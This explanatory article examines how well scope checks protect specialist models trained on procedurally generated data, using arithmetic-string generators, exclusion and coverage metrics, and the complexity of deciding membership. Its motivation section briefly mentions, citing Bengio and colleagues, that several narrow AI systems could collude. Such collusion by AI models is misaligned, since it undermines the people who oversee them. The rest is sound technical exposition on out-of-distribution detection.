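# Generator Expressiveness and the Strength of Scope Checks for Models Trained on Procedurally Generated Data

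## Generators, their supports and scope checks

Procedural data generation means training a machine-learning model on examples that a program writes, rather than examples that people collect from the world. The program makes some random choices, builds an input from them and usually computes the correct answer too, so a developer can have as many labelled examples as the available computing power allows. For example, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the rules of the board game Go fit on one page of code, although playing well takes a comparatively large neural network. They say AlphaGo became superhuman because it could train on games generated from those rules.

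A developer who trains a model only on one program's output has a complete written description of where the training data came from. A separate test can therefore check each input before the model processes it and reject any that the program could not have produced, which is not possible for most models. How much protection this gives depends on the range of outputs the program can produce.

### Why some researchers want narrow models

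A *specialist* is a model trained for one fixed, limited set of tasks. Most current practice favors general models. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that the most competent system in any domain is now a general one, and that developers who want a domain-specific model typically fine-tune a general model instead of training a new one.

Their first argument for narrow models is efficiency, because a coding assistant carries much knowledge that no coding task needs. They also suggest that narrow systems may be safer, with fewer dangerous capabilities (such as helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons) and internal workings that people may find easier to understand and verify. More speculatively, they suggest that a collection of narrow tools might carry less risk of humans losing control, since acting autonomously in the world takes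 a wide range of skills. These arguments are the paper's motivation rather than its findings. Its experiments study how to train or prune narrow networks. In one experiment, networks learned some narrow skills much faster from a broader mix of tasks. The authors did not test their pruned image and language models outside the narrow domain.

In their work on agents, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system poses loss-of-control dangers only if it combines intelligence, goals and means of acting on the world, and that narrow training limits the intelligence. They don't claim that this removes the risk, since several narrow systems could collude. A developer can also restrict what each system is able to do, so that a driving system can only drive.

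They mention two routes to such a system, training on a limited dataset and distilling a general model into a smaller one. The difference matters here because a distilled specialist indirectly reflects all the data its parent model learned from, which no short program describes, while a specialist trained from scratch on a program's output has no parent model.

### Seeds, supports and accepted sets

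A *generator* is a program that turns random choices into training examples. It can be written as x = G(z), where the *seed* z is the sequence of random choices for one example and x is the resulting input.

The running example uses three generators of strings over an alphabet of 16 symbols: the ten digits and + − × =.

- **Generator A** writes the sum of two numbers, such as 37+58. It draws a digit at random, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to add another digit or stop; it writes a plus sign; it builds the second number like the first. Leading zeros can occur. The specialist's task is to return the answer, here 95.
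- **Generator B** writes two or more numbers, built in the same way and joined by +, − or ×, without brackets: 12×4−7, for instance. Coin flips decide how many numbers there are.
- **Generator C** draws the text of a program at random in a general-purpose programming language, runs it and, if the program stops, outputs what it printed, provided the output uses only the 16 symbols. It might produce 37+58, or ))==(, or a thousand sevens in a row. C is a *universal generator*, one that samples arbitrary programs and outputs what they print.

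Brackets and the equals sign belong to the alphabet because a user might type them, though neither A nor B ever does.

The probability of a string is the total probability of all the seeds that lead to it:

P(x) = Σ P(z), summed over every z with G(z) = x.

The *support* of the generator is the set of all inputs with P(x) > 0, where P(x) is a density for continuous data such as images. *Membership* is the property of lying in that set. A string is in A's support if it consists of exactly one plus sign with at least one digit on each side. A string is in B's support if it contains only digits and the three operators, has at least one operator, begins and ends with a digit, and never has two operators side by side. Every string in A's support is also in B's, and C can produce every string in both. The generators therefore increase from A to C in *expressiveness*, the range of inputs and structures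 that a generator's language can describe.

A *scope check* is a test that runs before the specialist and accepts or rejects an input. The idea is not specific to generators. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) describes a reliable pipeline as one that first determines whether it can process a given sample, and only then uses the network's prediction. The inputs that a check accepts form its *accepted set*, T. T equals the support if the check computes membership exactly, but often it will not. A check for A that only looks for forbidden symbols would wrongly accept +++, and one that caps numbers at twenty digits would reject strings that A can produce.

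Two ratios describe how good a check is. Let R be a stated reference set of out-of-scope inputs and U the inputs that users need handled. Then

exclusion = |R \ T| / |R|  and  coverage = |U ∩ T| / |U|.

*Exclusion* is the share of R that the check rejects, and *coverage* is the share of U that it accepts. A *vacuous check* accepts nearly every input, so acceptance carries almost no information.

A toy task from Michaud and colleagues shows how simple an exact scope check can be. Each input is a string of control bits followed by task bits. The control bits select some of the task bits, and the network must predict whether the number of ones among the selected bits is odd or even. One setup has 4 control bits and 64 task bits, and its training data contains five of the sixteen possible control patterns: each control bit on by itself, and all four on together. The task bits can take any values,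 so each pattern comes with 2⁶⁴ strings. An exact scope check still only needs to compare the four control bits with the five permitted patterns, and it rejects eleven sixteenths of all 68-bit strings.

### Knowing the code and guessing from samples

Most research on unfamiliar inputs, a field called out-of-distribution detection, is done without access to the generator's code. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), defines the field's aim as detecting test samples drawn from a different distribution than the training data. For most of the field, "different" means a new kind of label, such as a photograph of an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs. A change of style or lighting does not count, since a good classifier ought to cope with it. The survey makes an exception for models that their designers never meant to transfer,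 such as game-playing systems, which should refuse any input from outside the training environment. A specialist with a scope check belongs in this category.

Detection is difficult for ordinary detectors because they have only samples to work from. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) formalize this problem in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. A learner can draw any number of examples from the training distribution but never sees the other distribution. At test time it receives a mixture of the two and must identify which distribution each input came from. Perfect detection is impossible if both distributions can produce the same inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can be unlearnable even when the supports do not overlap and the number of samples has no fixed limit, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample. Extra assumptions,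 such as a guaranteed minimum distance between the two supports, make detection learnable in some cases.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove related impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. They also prove that, with fully connected networks and non-overlapping supports, detection is learnable exactly when the input space is finite, as it is for strings up to some maximum length. Learnability here describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, whereas in the bit-string task, a run of two billion examples with a single control pattern covers at most about one in nine billion of the strings with that pattern.

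Suppose someone sees a million strings from generator A and nothing else. Every string has one plus sign, and the longest number has around twenty digits. They can make sensible guesses about whether A ever produces 2+3+4 or a thirty-digit number, but the sample can't settle either question. The code shows that A can produce a thirty-digit number but never produces 2+3+4.

Commonly used detectors often perform worse than one would expect, because many of them do not directly measure whether an input is out of distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examine detectors built on a trained classifier, which use either the classifier's uncertainty about its label or the distance between the input's internal features and those of the training data. Training does not encourage a classifier to learn features that do not help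 separate its own classes. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard feature-distance score separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Across 14 image models, uncertainty-based detectors accepted more than 60 per cent of out-of-distribution images on average, at a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of images from the training distribution. A membership test on a generator's code does not use the specialist, so it cannot have these faults.

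### Outside the support, or merely improbable

A string can be extremely rare and still be in a generator's support. Generator A draws each digit uniformly from ten and then flips a coin, so a particular number with k digits has probability (1/20)ᵏ. The string 7+5 therefore has probability 1/400. A particular sum of two thirty-digit numbers has probability (1/20)⁶⁰, roughly one in 10⁷⁸, so no training run will contain it. That sum is still in the support, while 7−5 is outside it because its probability is exactly zero.

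A detector that thresholds probability would reject the long sum along with 7−5, and someone would have to choose the threshold. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this approach has problems even when the detector has a perfect model of the data's density. Infinitely many different regions hold 95 per cent of the probability. For continuous data, an invertible change of coordinates can also alter which points have high density, or even make the density the same everywhere, without changing the underlying objects. Their analysis assumes a density above zero at every point, so no point lies outside the support and "outlier" is always a matter of degree. Membership in the support is preserved under any continuous invertible recoding f with a continuous inverse, since x lies in the old support exactly when f(x) lies in the new one.

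A point can have high density without being a typical sample. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the example of a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the origin, but when d is large, almost every sample falls in a thin shell about √d from the origin. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) states that likelihoods can determine whether a point lies in the support, but not where the probability is concentrated. A scope check only needs to determine whether a point lies in the support.

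It also helps to be clear about what a verdict proves. Li and colleagues stress that the probability of an input under the training distribution is not the probability that the input came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, if a share α of incoming inputs comes from another source with distribution Q, then

P(other source | x) = α Q(x) / (α Q(x) + (1 − α) P(x)).

When P(x) = 0, this equals 1 for any input the other source can produce, regardless of Q and α. Rejection by an exact check is therefore conclusive, even without a model of the foreign inputs. Acceptance is weaker because when P(x) > 0, the answer depends on Q and α, which the developer usually doesn't know.

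"Out-of-support" can mean something different in few-shot learning, where a model must classify from a handful of labelled examples. *One Representation to Rule Them All* (Kvinge, Howland and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an input whose class has no labelled example, even though the input comes from the same data distribution as the rest. Such an input can lie well inside a generator's support.

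### The trade-off

A specialist can learn more from a more expressive generator, but the scope check is weaker. Suppose generator G₂ can produce everything that G₁ can and more, and both have exact checks. G₁'s check then rejects every input that G₂'s check rejects. So for any fixed reference set, moving from G₁ to G₂ cannot raise exclusion or lower coverage. The check for A rejects 12×4−7. The check for B accepts it, as it must if users want such expressions handled, but still rejects 12×(4−7). The check for C is exact but rejects nothing, because any string over the 16 symbols is printed by some program, and C has some chance of drawing that program.

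Besides accepting too much, a check can fail because it cannot be computed. An input x is in the support if some seed produces it, but a generator's code only maps seeds to inputs. For generators A and B, the string itself shows how the generator could have built it. For other generators, searching for a seed may take impractically long, and for some, no algorithm gives the right verdict on every input. The developer then has to use an approximate check, which may accept inputs outside the support, reject inputs inside it, or both.

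## How to measure what a scope check excludes

The same scope check can look very strong on one reference set and weak on another, so an exclusion figure means little unless the developer names the set. The easiest set to use is every string of a given length, because it requires no knowledge of users and, for generators like A and B, a developer can count the accepted strings exactly. A more informative set contains inputs outside the specialist's task that people might still send to it.

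### Bits excluded at a given length

Let N(n) be the number of strings of length n that a check accepts. An alphabet of 16 symbols allows 16ⁿ strings of that length, so

bits excluded at length n = −log₂(N(n) / 16ⁿ).

A check that accepts half of all strings excludes one bit, and each additional bit halves the accepted fraction. A vacuous check excludes close to zero bits.

For generator A at n = 20, the plus sign can't come first or last, which leaves 18 positions for it, and each of the other 19 symbols can be any digit. A's check therefore accepts 18 × 10¹⁹ of the 16²⁰ possible strings. That is about 0.015 per cent, or one string in roughly 6,700, which corresponds to 12.7 bits.

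B takes slightly more work. Let a(n) be the number of strings of length n that obey B's rules, except that they need not contain an operator. The last symbol is one of ten digits. If the symbol before it is also a digit, the first n−1 symbols form a shorter string of the same kind. If it is one of the three operators, the first n−2 symbols do. Hence

a(n) = 10a(n−1) + 30a(n−2), with a(0) = 0 and a(1) = 10.

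This gives a(2) = 100, a(3) = 1,300 and a(20) ≈ 5.11 × 10²¹, which is about 0.42 per cent of all strings. B never writes plain numbers, and subtracting those 10²⁰ strings leaves 0.41 per cent. B's check excludes 7.9 bits with either figure. C's check excludes 0 bits because it rejects nothing.

Most of these bits come from excluding symbols that the generator never uses. A looser check for A that accepted any mixture of digits and plus signs, even +++, would already exclude 20 × log₂(16/11) = 10.8 bits. Requiring exactly one plus sign, between two numbers, adds only 1.9 bits. For B, the symbols account for 6.0 bits and their arrangement for 1.9.

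### Growth rates

The number of bits a check excludes depends on the string length n. At n = 40, A's check excludes 25.2 bits and B's excludes 15.2, about twice as many as at n = 20. The growth rate of a check's accepted set summarises the check without fixing a length. *On Minimizers of Minimum Density* (2025) defines the growth rate of a language (any set of strings) as the value that N(n)^(1/n) approaches as n increases (strictly, its limit superior). If the growth rate is r, the check excludes about log₂(16/r) bits per symbol on long strings.

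The supports of A and B are regular languages, so a finite automaton can recognise them. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to what it reads. *Growth rates, stable subgroups, and regular languages* (2026) uses the standard method for finding r for such a language, which starts with a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the number of symbols that take the automaton from state i to state j. The m-th power of this matrix counts the paths of m symbols between states, and the largest eigenvalue of the original matrix is r.

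*Finding the growth rate of a regular language in polynomial time* (Krieger, Rampersad and Shallit, 2007) gives the more precise result. Once we remove the states that the automaton can't reach or can't accept from, the number of strings of length m grows like rᵐ × m^(d−1), up to a constant factor. Here d is the size of the largest Jordan block belonging to r. For these generators, d is the number of loops with growth rate r that a string can pass through one after another.

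After B's automaton has read an operator, it moves between two states, "just read a digit" and "just read an operator". From the digit state, ten symbols lead back to the digit state and three lead to the operator state. From the operator state, ten symbols lead to the digit state and none lead back to the operator state. The eigenvalues of the matrix of these counts satisfy r² = 10r + 30, as in the recurrence, and the larger is 5 + √55 ≈ 12.42. B has d = 1. A's automaton has one loop of ten digits before the plus sign and another after it, so r = 10 and d = 2, which agrees with the exact count, (n−2) × 10ⁿ⁻¹. On long strings, A's check excludes about 0.68 bits per symbol, B's about 0.37 and C's none.

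Growth rates can miss large changes in what a generator produces. *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications* (Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues, 2018) compares software specifications by the logarithm of the growth rate, and shows that a language can gain strings while this number stays the same. The paper fixes this by adding a new symbol that joins accepted strings end to end, after which any added string raises the growth rate. Without that symbol, generator A's growth rate stays at 10 if it also starts writing sums of three numbers, and only d changes, from 2 to 3. At length 20, the check then accepts another 136 × 10¹⁸ strings, because there are 136 ways to divide 18 digits among three numbers. Measured by exact count, the check weakens only from 12.7 bits to 11.9, even though the generator has gained a whole new task.

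### Four neighbouring tasks

Suppose the developer wants a specialist that adds two numbers and nothing else. Its users will probably also try other arithmetic on it, so a reasonable reference set contains equal numbers of subtractions (7−5), multiplications (12×4), three-term sums (2+3+4) and expressions with brackets (12×(4−7)), all written with unsigned whole numbers.

A's check rejects all four kinds. B's check rejects only the bracketed expressions, because B can write the other three. C's check accepts everything.

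| Check | Random 20-symbol strings rejected | Bits excluded | Growth rate | Neighbouring tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.985% | 12.7 | 10 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 99.59% | 7.9 | 12.42 | 1 of 4 |
| C | 0% | 0 | 16 | 0 of 4 |

On random strings, A and B look almost equally strong, but on the neighbouring tasks B's exclusion is 25 per cent. Random strings are a poor model of what people type. About 98 per cent of random 20-symbol strings contain a bracket or an equals sign, and many of the rest have operators in impossible places. People who send a specialist the wrong task usually send something well-formed, with much the same symbols and structure as the right task. An expressive generator is likely to produce the same structures, so exclusion of random strings overstates how strong a check is, and the error is largest for the most expressive generators.

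A check that excludes close to zero bits is vacuous, whatever reference set the developer might have preferred, but a high bit count doesn't show that a check is meaningful.

### Coverage against exclusion

A developer could reach full exclusion by rejecting every input, so exclusion should be reported with coverage. On a graph with exclusion on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical axis, a check that rejects everything is at the bottom right, and one that accepts everything, such as C's, is at the top left. A check that ignores the input and accepts at random is on the straight line between those corners. The best possible check is at the top right.

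Now suppose that users need sums of two numbers and sums of three numbers equally often, so three-term sums move from the reference set to the set of needed inputs. The reference set now has equal shares of subtraction, multiplication and brackets, which the developer wants to keep out. A's check has 100 per cent exclusion but only 50 per cent coverage. B's has full coverage and 33 per cent exclusion. C's has full coverage and no exclusion. From A to B to C, the points never move down or to the right, because each support contains the one before.

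But a generator that writes sums of two or more numbers, using only plus signs, would reach 100 per cent on both coverage and exclusion. Its support contains A's and lies inside B's. B scores lower on exclusion because it also writes minus and multiplication signs, which these users don't need. A more expressive generator can therefore raise coverage without lowering exclusion, if it adds only structures that users need.

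Research on out-of-distribution detection uses a similar graph. Most detectors score each input. Moving the threshold traces a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) names AUROC as a standard metric, along with the false positive rate at 95 per cent true positives. That rate is one minus exclusion when the threshold lets through 95 per cent of inputs from the training distribution.

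An exact membership test has no threshold, so it gives a single point. It accepts all of the generator's own samples by construction, but its coverage can still be below 100 per cent because the needed inputs come from users. If one in ten requests to add two numbers ends with an equals sign, as in 37+58=, A's check rejects those requests and its coverage is only 90 per cent.

### What a clean test result shows

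For A, B and C, the rules determine which inputs the check accepts. When the reference set is a log of real requests, or the check is only approximate, a developer has to test the check on a sample. Suppose it accepts none of 1,000 out-of-scope inputs. If its true false acceptance rate on that kind of input is p, the probability of this result is (1−p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.003. The 95 per cent upper bound on the false acceptance rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent. More generally, the bound is about 3/n after n trials with no false acceptances, so a bound of one in a million would take about three million such trials.

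The bound applies only to the reference set, and it assumes that the test inputs are independent random draws from that set. B's check would always pass a test on 1,000 bracketed expressions, and it would pass a test on 1,000 random strings of length 40 about 97 per cent of the time. After passing either test, the developer could correctly report a bound of 0.3 per cent, even though the check would still accept every subtraction.

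### Choosing the reference set

Detector researchers have the same problem. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues point out that the set of possible foreign inputs is infinite and that the usual pairings of training and test data are fairly arbitrary. Detectors already score almost perfectly on some of these pairings. For example, a vision transformer (a common type of image model) trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles scored an AUROC above 0.995 when the foreign images were house numbers. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that several popular test sets differ greatly in content from the training images, which makes them less representative of practical use.

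The closest published parallel to the four neighbouring tasks is a study of banking chatbots, *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took fifteen kinds of banking request, withheld five that resembled some of the other ten, and trained language models on five examples of each remaining kind. They measured how often the models rejected the withheld requests and, for comparison, unrelated requests from *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). The RoBERTa model rejected 97.0 per cent of the unrelated requests but only 78.4 per cent of the withheld banking requests. Its accuracy on in-scope requests was the same in both tests.

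Another model, ELECTRA, seemed to show the reverse, rejecting 89.4 per cent of the withheld requests and 87.3 per cent of the unrelated ones. However, Zhang and colleagues tuned the rejection threshold separately for each test, and ELECTRA's higher rejection rate came with lower accuracy on in-scope requests, at 64.8 per cent compared with 75.5 per cent.

Image detectors show a similar gap. Mukhoti and colleagues generated images that look like the training data but belong to none of its classes. A group of five vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, scored 0.983 against photographs of textures and 0.881 against the generated images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers and found that the category of test set explained 34 per cent of the variation in AUROC, more than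 the choice of detector or of training method. These results show how much a score can change when only the reference set changes, but they all come from learned detectors, so the numbers don't carry over to a membership test.

It is less clear whether an easy test set ranks detectors correctly. Mukhoti and colleagues found that models kept broadly the same order on their harder images as on conventional test sets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, sorted test sets into near, middle and far by measured distance from the training data, and found that which kinds of detector performed best depended on that distance. The same test set of house-number images was at middle distance from one training set and far from another. A developer therefore can't assume that a reference set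 near to another generator's data will be near to their own.

A reference set can also contain inputs that belong in scope. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 images from each of several test sets for ImageNet and found that 59.5 per cent of the usable images in one set, and 57.0 per cent in another called Species, showed something from an ImageNet class. Accepting these images is correct but lowers a detector's score. This may partly explain why Species was the only test set on which Mukhoti and colleagues' detectors scored lower than on their own generated images. Developers can avoid the problem by sorting inputs according to a written description of the task. They shouldn't use the scope check itself to clean the reference set, because removing everything the check accepts would guarantee 100 per cent exclusion.

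A detector with a good average can still fail badly on particular classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement test set of 64 classes and checked every image by hand. The detector with the best average, a vision transformer with a feature-distance score, accepted none of the plain black, white or grey images in a separate synthetic test. But it accepted 98 per cent of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble the sea lions in ImageNet, and 84 per cent of doughnuts, which it often took for bagels. The synthetic test was still useful, because it showed that the same score on a different network accepted every black, white and grey image.

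Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each class as well as the average, and counting a detector as failing a simple synthetic test if it accepts more than 10 per cent of the test's inputs. For B's check, that would mean reporting that it excludes 0 per cent of subtraction, multiplication and three-term sums and 100 per cent of brackets, along with the average of 25 per cent.

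## How hard membership is to decide

The exclusion figures for A, B and C are based on the assumption that a check can determine whether a string is in the support. How hard that is depends on the kind of rules the generator follows.

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky arranged grammars, which are sets of rules for rewriting symbols, into four nested classes called the Chomsky hierarchy. A generator can use a grammar by starting from a single symbol, applying rules at random until none applies, and outputting the resulting string. Grammars with looser restrictions on their rules can describe more sets of strings, but membership in those sets is generally harder to decide. The table starts with finite lists, which are simpler than any of the four classes.

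| Generator | Example | Cost of deciding membership at length n |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of templates | Sums of two one-digit numbers | One lookup, in time proportional to n |
| Regular grammar | A and B | Proportional to n |
| Context-free grammar | B with nested brackets | At most proportional to n³ |
| Context-sensitive grammar | Rules that depend on neighbouring symbols | PSPACE-complete in general, with no fast method known |
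| Unrestricted grammar, or a program with no time limit | A program that runs other programs | Undecidable, though a search can eventually confirm a "yes" |

### Grammars

For a regular grammar, the check is a finite automaton that takes one step per symbol. On 12×−7, B's automaton stops at the fourth symbol because it is the second operator in a row.

Nested brackets need more than this. An automaton has a fixed number of states, so it loses count of the open brackets once the nesting is deep enough. A context-free grammar can describe them. Here is one for bracketed arithmetic, with single-digit numbers to keep it short:

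- E → any digit
- E → E R and R → P E, where P is +, − or ×
- E → L Q and Q → E C, where L is an opening bracket and C a closing one

Each rule replaces a symbol with either two symbols or one character, which is the form that the CYK algorithm needs (the initials are those of Cocke, Younger and Kasami). The algorithm goes through every substring, shortest first, and records which symbols could have produced it. For the string (1+2) it finds:

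- **Length 1:** the five characters are L, E, P, E and C.
- **Length 2:** +2 is a P followed by an E, which makes an R, and 2) is an E followed by a C, which makes a Q. No rule fits (1 or 1+.
- **Length 3:** 1+2 is an E followed by an R, which makes an E.
- **Length 4:** 1+2) is an E followed by a C, which makes a Q.
- **Length 5:** (1+2) is an L followed by a Q, which makes an E.

E is the starting symbol, so the string is in the support. Without the closing bracket, no symbol would cover the whole string and the check would reject it.

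The algorithm tries every way of cutting each substring in two and compares each cut with the rules. A string of n symbols has (n³ − n)/6 such cuts, which is 20 for this string and about 167 million for a string of 1,000 symbols. An ordinary computer can manage that. For bracketed arithmetic and other deterministic context-free languages, a different kind of parser needs only time proportional to n.

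In a context-sensitive grammar, a rule may apply only next to particular symbols, but no rule may shorten the string, so every intermediate string on the way to x has at most n symbols. There are finitely many such strings, so a search through them always ends. The search can take a very long time, because the rules can make a row of m binary digits count from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1 before the generator finishes. Membership for these grammars is PSPACE-complete in general, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input's length. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists. If every rule makes the string longer, however, a derivation has fewer than n steps, and membership for any fixed grammar takes only polynomial time.

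These are upper limits for each class, and membership can be much easier to decide for a particular generator. For example, a generator might write correct sums with their answers, such as 37+58=95. No context-free grammar describes this set, because it includes strings such as 0+473=473, where the grammar would have to copy a number of any length. Checking a string still only requires doing the addition.

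### Programs without a time limit

Suppose a generator draws the text of a program at random, runs the program, and outputs the text if the program stops. The generator's support is the set of all programs that stop. An exact check for membership in that set would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If an algorithm H could always tell whether a program stops, someone could write a program that applies H to its own text and then does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about that program.

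A search can still confirm membership. It runs the generator on the first seed for one step, then on the first two seeds for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. If any seed produces x, the search eventually finds it. If none does, the search never ends, and an observer can never tell it apart from a search that needs more time.

C, which outputs what the program printed instead of the program's text, can produce everything, so an exact check only has to accept every input. Membership therefore does not always get harder to decide as the support grows. The difficulty lies in the boundary between what a generator can and can't produce, and C has no such boundary. Proving that C's support contains everything took an argument specific to C, because by Rice's theorem no general procedure can determine this from a generator's code.

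### The seed as a certificate

Generators for training data have to finish in a reasonable time, so suppose that for every x in the support, some seed makes the generator output x in a number of steps polynomial in the length of x. In that time the generator can read only polynomially many random choices, so the part of the seed it uses is short. Anyone who has that part can prove that x is in the support by rerunning the generator and comparing its output with x. Membership for such a generator is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can verify in polynomial time.

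A developer who stores seeds with the training examples can quickly verify that any of them is in the support. A user who types 37+58 supplies no seed, so the check has to find one or show that none exists. Trying every seed is infeasible even for fairly small generators. With 100 random bits there are about 10³⁰ seeds, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. There is also no obvious counterpart to a seed that would prove an input is outside the support.

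A better method than brute force often exists, as with A and B, but some fast generators probably have none. Consider one that writes logical formulas, in which variables that can be true or false are joined by "and", "or" and "not". It works as follows:

1. Draw a formula at random, and draw a value for each of its variables.
2. If these values make the formula true, output the formula.
3. Otherwise, output the fixed formula "p".

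Every output is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes it true. Every satisfiable formula is also a possible output, because the generator has some chance of drawing it together with values that make it true. The support is therefore exactly the set of satisfiable formulas. It contains "(p or q) and not p", which is true when p is false and q is true, but not "p and not p", which is false for every choice of values.

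Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable was the first problem proved NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Unless such algorithms exist (that is, unless P = NP), this generator has no exact check that is always fast. Yet the generator is simple and never has to solve a formula, because it draws the variables' values along with the formula.

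All the difficulty comes from the filter in step 2. Without it, the generator would output every well-formed formula, and a context-free parser would be an exact check. A developer could still use that parser, but it would accept "p and not p" and every other unsatisfiable formula. Any generator that discards examples after a test, such as one that keeps only solvable puzzles, may have the same problem.

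NP-completeness concerns the hardest inputs. Many formulas are easy to decide, and solvers settle many large ones in practice, so a check in this example may still be usable even though it can't be guaranteed to be fast.

### A tiny support with no useful check

Cryptography provides a worse case, in which almost every input is hard. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. A generator that turns n random bits into 2n bits has 2ⁿ seeds, so it can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings, a fraction of at most 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 128, an exact check would exclude at least 128 bits, compared with 12.7 bits for A's check at length 20, so by that measure the generator looks extremely narrow.

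Now let D be any efficient check. The generator is secure if the probability that D accepts one of its outputs and the probability that D accepts a random string of 2n bits differ by at most some negligible ε. If D accepts everything the generator can produce, the probability for outputs is 1, and therefore

P(D accepts a random string) ≥ 1 − ε.

So D is vacuous, even though more than 99.9 per cent of strings lie outside the support as soon as n reaches 10.

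Allowing the check to reject some genuine outputs does not help. If D accepts a share c of them, it must accept at least c − ε of random strings, and so it rejects at most 1 − c + ε. When the needed inputs are the generator's own outputs and the reference set consists of random strings, this gives

coverage + exclusion ≤ 1 + ε,

ignoring the few random strings that happen to be in the support. On the graph of coverage against exclusion, no efficient check can get noticeably above the line for a check that accepts at random.

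Giving the check more computing power does not help either, as long as it stays polynomial. The primer *Pseudorandom Generators* notes that in the standard definition the test may be more complex than the generator. The result does depend on the unproven assumption that secure generators exist, which much of modern cryptography also relies on. Membership for this generator is in NP by the certificate argument, so if P = NP, an efficient exact check would exist and the generator would not be secure.

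The generator can also be very simple. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, studied generative adversarial networks, in which a generator network learns to produce data that a discriminator network can't tell from real examples. They assume that "local" pseudorandom generators exist, in which each output bit depends on only a few seed bits. They prove that some generator networks with a constant number of layers then produce a distribution far from the target, although no discriminator with polynomial size and a polynomial limit on its sensitivity to small input changes can detect the difference. They also built a generator from a well-known candidate for a local pseudorandom generator, and a discriminator trained in the usual way failed to tell its output from uniform noise. As they acknowledge, a better discriminator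 might have succeeded. A scope check learned from examples would face the same difficulty as the discriminator.

Few people would write a training-data generator like this on purpose. But a single cryptographic step, such as encrypting the text under a random key before writing it out, could be enough to make membership hard to decide.

Ordinary programs also get their random choices from a pseudorandom generator, often one that starts from a seed of about 64 bits. With such a seed, generator A has at most 2⁶⁴ possible first outputs, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, while there are 10⁶⁰ sums of two thirty-digit numbers. A check that accepted only the reachable strings would be hard to compute and would reject nearly all of the long sums that the specialist ought to answer. This is a good reason to define the support over all possible sequences of random choices.

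### With samples instead of code

Someone who has only samples from a generator must first work out which set of strings the samples come from. E. Mark Gold formalized this problem in 1967. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes his model as a game. An adversary picks a language (a set of strings) from a list of candidates that the learner knows. The adversary then shows the learner strings from that language one at a time, in any order, so that every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate the adversary picked. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is correct. The learner never sees a string from outside the language and gets no feedback on its guesses.

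Identification can fail even when the learner knows almost everything about the generator. Let Aₖ be the version of A whose numbers have at most k digits, and suppose the candidates are A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, together with A itself. The adversary first shows all 100 strings of A₁ over and over. These could be the whole language, so a successful learner must eventually guess A₁. The adversary then shows all of A₂ until the learner guesses A₂, moves on to A₃, and continues forever. Every string in A eventually appears, so A is the correct answer, but the learner changes its guess infinitely many times and never settles on A.

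Gold proved that identification fails for every superfinite collection, which *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) defines as one that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The regular languages are such a collection, so identification can fail even when membership is very easy to decide. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar proof in which every candidate is an infinite sequence of evenly spaced integers, so the failure does not depend on including finite candidates.

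Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980, and *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) restates it. Each candidate L needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings such that no candidate that is a proper subset of L contains all of them. Once the tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess L without the risk that the true language is one of those subsets. Generator A has no tell-tale among these candidates. Any finite set of sums has a longest number, and if that number has 23 digits, the smaller candidate A₂₃ contains the whole set.

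If the learner could rule out A, guessing the smallest cap that fits the samples would work. More generally, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts Gold's result that a learner can identify any collection of finite languages, and an early result of Angluin's that the same is true of "pattern languages", which consist of the strings that fit a template with blanks. A learner can also identify the language from any finite list of candidates. Even then, the learner may never be sure its guess is right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. The next string could have odd length no matter how many even-length strings the learner has seen.

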